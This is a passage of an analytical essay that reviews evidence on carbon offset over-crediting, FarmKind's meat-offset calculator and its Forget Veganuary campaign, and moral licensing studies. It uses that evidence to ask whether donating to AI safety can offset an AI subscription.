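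Forest protection offsets have had the closest scrutiny. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, compared projects with unprotected control areas. They found that some projects did not reduce deforestation and the rest reduced it by much less than claimed. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that the study covered 26 sites on three continents, 18 of which had published enough about their baselines to check the claims.

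Estimates of the shortfall vary between research teams. Two studies by West's team put the real share at about 8%, while Guizar-Coutiño's team got 42% from a partly different set of projects. For the 26 projects that both teams assessed, the figures were 10.5% and 18.5%, and the teams agreed only loosely about which projects had done well. Verra, which runs the standard these projects used, calls West's conclusions "patently unreliable" in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) and objects, among other things, that the sample covered only about a quarter of the 93 registered projects.

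Later work has mostly confirmed the over-claiming, though it suggests that many projects did protect some forest. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations, including those by West's and Tang's teams, covering 44 projects. In 36 of the 44, the forest lost fewer trees than comparable land did, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates justify. The average project claimed about four times too much. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, avoided more deforestation than they had claimed.

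Swinfield and colleagues found that global satellite maps showed the project areas losing 0.26% of their forest a year, against 0.17% in the developers' own figures. People in the industry had argued that these maps, which academics use, miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues instead blame the areas that developers chose for comparison, along with unrealistic forecasts. One Peruvian project's comparison area took about 14 hours to reach on average, while the project itself took more than 25, so loggers and farmers were always more likely to clear the comparison area.

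*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* examines 23 projects and rules out hidden differences between them and the academics' control areas as the explanation for over-crediting, though it allows that flaws in the statistical models might still matter. According to *Embracing imperfection*, forest protection can cut emissions for as little as $1 a ton, but the system for verifying those cuts has failed.

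### Lawsuits and lost buyers

Customers have sued Apple and Delta Air Lines, which relied on such credits, under American state consumer-protection laws, and other large companies have lost similar cases abroad, according to Trellis' *How companies can lessen legal risk in carbon markets*. Delta had called itself the "world's first carbon neutral airline".

Trellis also describes a problem that better baselines would not solve. Credit schemes usually require projects to store carbon for between a few decades and a century, but carbon dioxide can stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The article recommends that companies stop claiming to have offset their emissions and instead claim to have counteracted the social damage, a smaller claim that puts a money value on temporary storage.

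The bad publicity hurt useful projects along with useless ones. Swinfield and colleagues say the controversy helped cut the value of the voluntary carbon market by more than $1.1 billion in 2023. Mongabay reported that Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, two scientists not involved in West's study, warned at the time that companies might stop paying for forest conservation for fear of being accused of greenwashing. AI safety organisations could face something similar if they raised a lot of money by promising to offset people's subscriptions and somebody then discredited the calculations.

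Subscribers currently face less pressure than airlines to calculate their offsets correctly. Someone who tells her friends that she has offset her ChatGPT subscription isn't selling them anything, so nobody has a reason under consumer law to check her claim.

### What it costs to offset meat

FarmKind, a platform that passes donations to six farmed-animal charities, runs the best-documented price calculator for meat. FarmKind's *How we estimate the impact of donations* (2024) sets out the method:

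1. Estimate how many animals of each kind farms raise in a year to feed one adult who eats meat. FarmKind uses food statistics from six rich English-speaking countries and adds animals that die before slaughter, which for shrimp is more than a quarter.
2. Estimate what it costs a charity to help one animal of that kind, from its past results. For laying hens, FarmKind takes the number of birds covered by companies' promises to stop using cages, and compares it with what The Humane League spent on winning them.
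3. Adjust for the fact that the help is only partial. Chickens raised to the standard that campaigners ask for suffer roughly 50% less, so a donor has to help two of them for each one she eats.
4. Multiply the number of animals by the adjusted cost, and add a margin for safety.

Suppose someone eats 20 chickens a year, and getting one chicken raised to the better standard costs 50 cents. With these made-up figures, she owes 20 × 2 × $0.50, or $20 a year, before adding the margin or counting other animals. FarmKind estimates $23 a month for the whole average diet.

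FarmKind acknowledges that much of its data comes from the charities themselves. Its price for cows depends on a forecast of how far one charity will speed up substitutes for meat, which FarmKind calls its weakest estimate. It describes its figures for how much suffering each reform prevents as "directionally accurate at best". It tries to compensate by leaning toward higher cost estimates. For a Brazilian pig campaign, it added 50% to the cost for work done in earlier years and another 250% for making companies keep their promises.

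An AI subscriber has far less evidence to work with than someone offsetting meat. People can roughly count caged hens and check whether a supermarket kept its cage-free promise, but Dickens could only guess what it would cost to cancel the harm done by AI companies.

FarmKind's *Using a diet offset calculator to encourage effective giving for farmed animals* describes its calculator as one of the platform's most effective tools for engaging new donors. In August 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 of his listeners' gifts to FarmKind, according to *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma? (2025)*. FarmKind later credited his show with raising more than $2.5 million.

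Donors might have given much of this money anyway. FarmKind raised about $13 for every dollar it spent in 2025, but estimates the figure at about $3 after allowing for what would have happened otherwise. Those figures cover all its fundraising, so the share that donors would not have given anyway could be higher or lower among people who used the calculator.

### The argument over Forget Veganuary

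In January 2026, FarmKind ran a publicity campaign called "Forget Veganuary". Veganuary is a charity that encourages people to try a vegan diet for the month. FarmKind hired three competitive eaters to talk about donating to offset what they ate, and built a website that joked that going vegan causes bloating and annoys your friends. Toni Vernelli, the public face of the campaign, was previously Veganuary's head of communications. *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign* (Donaldson, 2025) quotes her as calling vegan ideology damaging to the aim of reducing animal suffering.

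FarmKind's founders, who are both vegan, argue that most people will never give up meat. The share of Americans who are vegan has barely changed since 2012. Donations also aren't limited by how much meat a person eats, as changes in diet are. Many people who change their diet later give up, while a monthly donation continues automatically. The founders also think giving could lead people to change their diet later, because someone who has started helping animals has less reason to avoid thinking about them. One donor commented that he had committed to offsetting for life, at an estimated cost of about $54,000, and that there was less than a 5% chance he would ever have become a lifelong vegan.

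Much of the opposition came from people who like FarmKind. In the thread *pagw's shortform*, an employee of Coefficient Giving wrote in a personal capacity that the campaign invited infighting, attacked well-meaning people and felt dishonest. FarmKind had told Veganuary about its plans and wanted to use a playful quarrel to get into the newspapers. Veganuary, which supports both diet change and giving, replied that it had not helped shape the message or seen the website before the launch.

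The podcast The Animal Turn published a critique on its website that objects to offsetting itself. According to the critique, FarmKind invites people to "outsource your conscience", and its campaign makes money from the conflict people feel about eating animals without asking them to resolve it. This resembles the old complaint about indulgences.

The campaign cost roughly $18,000, and FarmKind attributes between $16,700 and $59,300 in donations to it. By that estimate, it raised between slightly less than it cost and about three times as much, a result FarmKind did not find exciting. A commenter noted that the estimate does not account for new donors who would have given in an ordinary January.

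FarmKind had not measured whether the campaign discouraged anyone from becoming vegan. It thought the risk was low, because anyone who could be swayed by a single headline was probably not about to change their diet. It also said it had not come across a vegan group that systematically checks whether its own messages backfire.

Suppose that 100 people start offsetting, and that 10 of them would otherwise have given up meat. Animals are better off only if the donations cancel more than 10% of the harm done by the 100 diets. The donations FarmKind's calculator suggests are meant to cancel all of it, so animals would still benefit if the calculator overstated the donations' effect by a factor of five. But if the error were as large as the forest projects', the donations would cancel only about 9% of the harm, and animals would be slightly worse off. This calculation leaves out people who read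 the headline, dropped the idea of going vegan and gave nothing.

The same test applies to AI subscriptions. Ladish wanted worried people to keep using AI, so he had little reason to mind if an offset kept them paying. For anyone who wants people to cancel, it matters how many of those who offset would otherwise have cancelled.

### Whether offsetting leads people to do more harm

Moral licensing means behaving worse after doing something good, because the good act seems to give permission. Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, looked for it among customers of the Californian utility PG&E who paid a small extra charge to offset the emissions from their electricity. They found that households used 1% to 3% more energy after joining the program.

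Their explanation is that a household that feels bad about its emissions behaves as if electricity cost more than its price. Suppose the guilt has the same effect as a charge of 2 cents a unit, and the offset costs 1 cent a unit. Joining replaces the guilt with the offset's cost, so electricity in effect becomes 1 cent cheaper and the household uses more. If the offset cost 3 cents, the household would use less.

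On this model, the price of an offset affects behaviour as well as the harm it cancels. A subscriber who feels that donating 6 cents per dollar makes up for her spending may be more willing to move from a $20 plan to a $200 one, whereas donating 1:1 would double the cost of every upgrade and give her a reason not to upgrade.

Harding and Rapson admit that they can't rule out the reverse explanation, that people joined because they expected to use more electricity. Even if offsetting did cause the increase, it was small. The PG&E charge rose with use, so households also bought offsets for the extra electricity. A household that used 3% more would have raised its net emissions only if less than about 3% of the claimed reductions were real. Most types of project in the table did better than that, though the wind farms and the American forests may not have.

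Harding and Rapson report that households in a 2012 study by Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh changed their behaviour after buying a small amount of green electricity, but not after buying more. If that also holds for AI, a gift of $1 a month may carry more risk of licensing than a gift of $20.

For companies, the effect looks larger. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) used the 2022 and 2023 scandals over worthless credits as a natural experiment, with data on more than 36,000 projects and up to about 17,000 firms. Firms that stopped buying credits or cut back then reduced their operational emissions per unit of revenue by about 12.7% more than similar firms that kept buying. The difference would have been about 7.4% even if every credit had been fully valid.

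But the firms chose for themselves whether to stop buying offsets. When easyJet announced in 2022 that it would stop, it said it would spend the money on newer aircraft, efficiency and cleaner fuel. A company that already had such plans would probably have cut its emissions anyway. Panizza and colleagues found no robust difference in total emissions, which include those from suppliers and purchased energy.

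Much of the remaining evidence on licensing comes from laboratory studies and small field experiments, and journals tend to publish the ones that find an effect. Harding and Rapson give an example from related research on nudges. One of them helped a utility send 50,000 letters that used well-known psychological techniques to sell green electricity. Nobody signed up, three people complained, and the experiment was never published.

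None of these studies followed people who offset AI subscriptions. A study that did would ideally record whether they move to a more expensive plan after they start donating, and whether their other gifts fall by the amount of the offset. The drop in other gifts could matter more. A 3% increase on a $20 subscription is 60 cents a month, whereas a donor who pays for a $20 offset by cutting $20 from her usual gift has not increased her total giving at all.

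### Why over-claiming would be harder to find in AI safety

In 2010, the Christian Science Monitor reported that a company had persuaded the Vatican to accept offsets from a new forest in Hungary, which would have made the Vatican the first carbon-free state. According to Harding and Rapson, the company closed and no trees were planted. Anyone could have checked this by visiting the site. A donor to AI safety can visit an office and see researchers at work, but she can't see whether their work has made a catastrophe less likely.

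Forest projects overstated the number of trees they saved by a factor of ten, even though the number still standing was never really in doubt. The dispute was over how many would have fallen without the projects, which researchers could work out only by comparing the protected forests with many similar ones that nobody had protected. Donations to AI safety have no such comparison, because we can't observe a world in which the donor kept her money. If an AI catastrophe never happens, every safety charity can claim some of the credit, and nobody could prove any of them wrong.

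The size of the harm is uncertain too. Airlines know how much fuel they burn, which is a much firmer starting point than any estimate of how far a subscription speeds up AI. But Baras points out that fuel data leaves out some of the emissions a passenger causes, such as those from building airports and from friends who fly more because of her example.

Forest developers could choose the comparison area that suited them. An AI subscriber has even more freedom, because she can pick any of the widely differing estimates of what she owes. She may honestly pick one that is too low because a low estimate is pleasant to believe.

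Swinfield and colleagues recommend giving the assessment to people with no stake in the result, leaving less room to choose a method, and issuing credits only after measuring what happened. AI safety donors could follow the first two recommendations fairly easily by having a body that neither sells AI nor receives the donations publish one price. They could follow the third only in part. An assessor could check whether a research group finished its work, whether an AI company used the results or whether a law passed, much as FarmKind checks promises about cages, but would still have to guess how much any of that reduced risk.

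Baras suggests buying extra offsets to cover the shortfall. If a subscriber assumed that the benefits of AI safety donations were overstated as much as those of the forest credits, she would multiply her offset by 10.7, raising the central price from $84 to about $900 a year. There is no reason to expect the same factor for AI safety, where the error could be much bigger, much smaller or in the other direction. But $900 is nearly four times the price of the subscription, and many people would rather cancel than pay that much.

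Faster emissions reductions also cost more. Baras found that Lufthansa offered passengers an immediate reduction for €770 a ton, or one ten years later for €20. Someone who thinks powerful AI may arrive within ten years can't treat the two as equivalent. A donation to a new safety organisation, which may need years to do anything useful, is probably closer to the €20 option.
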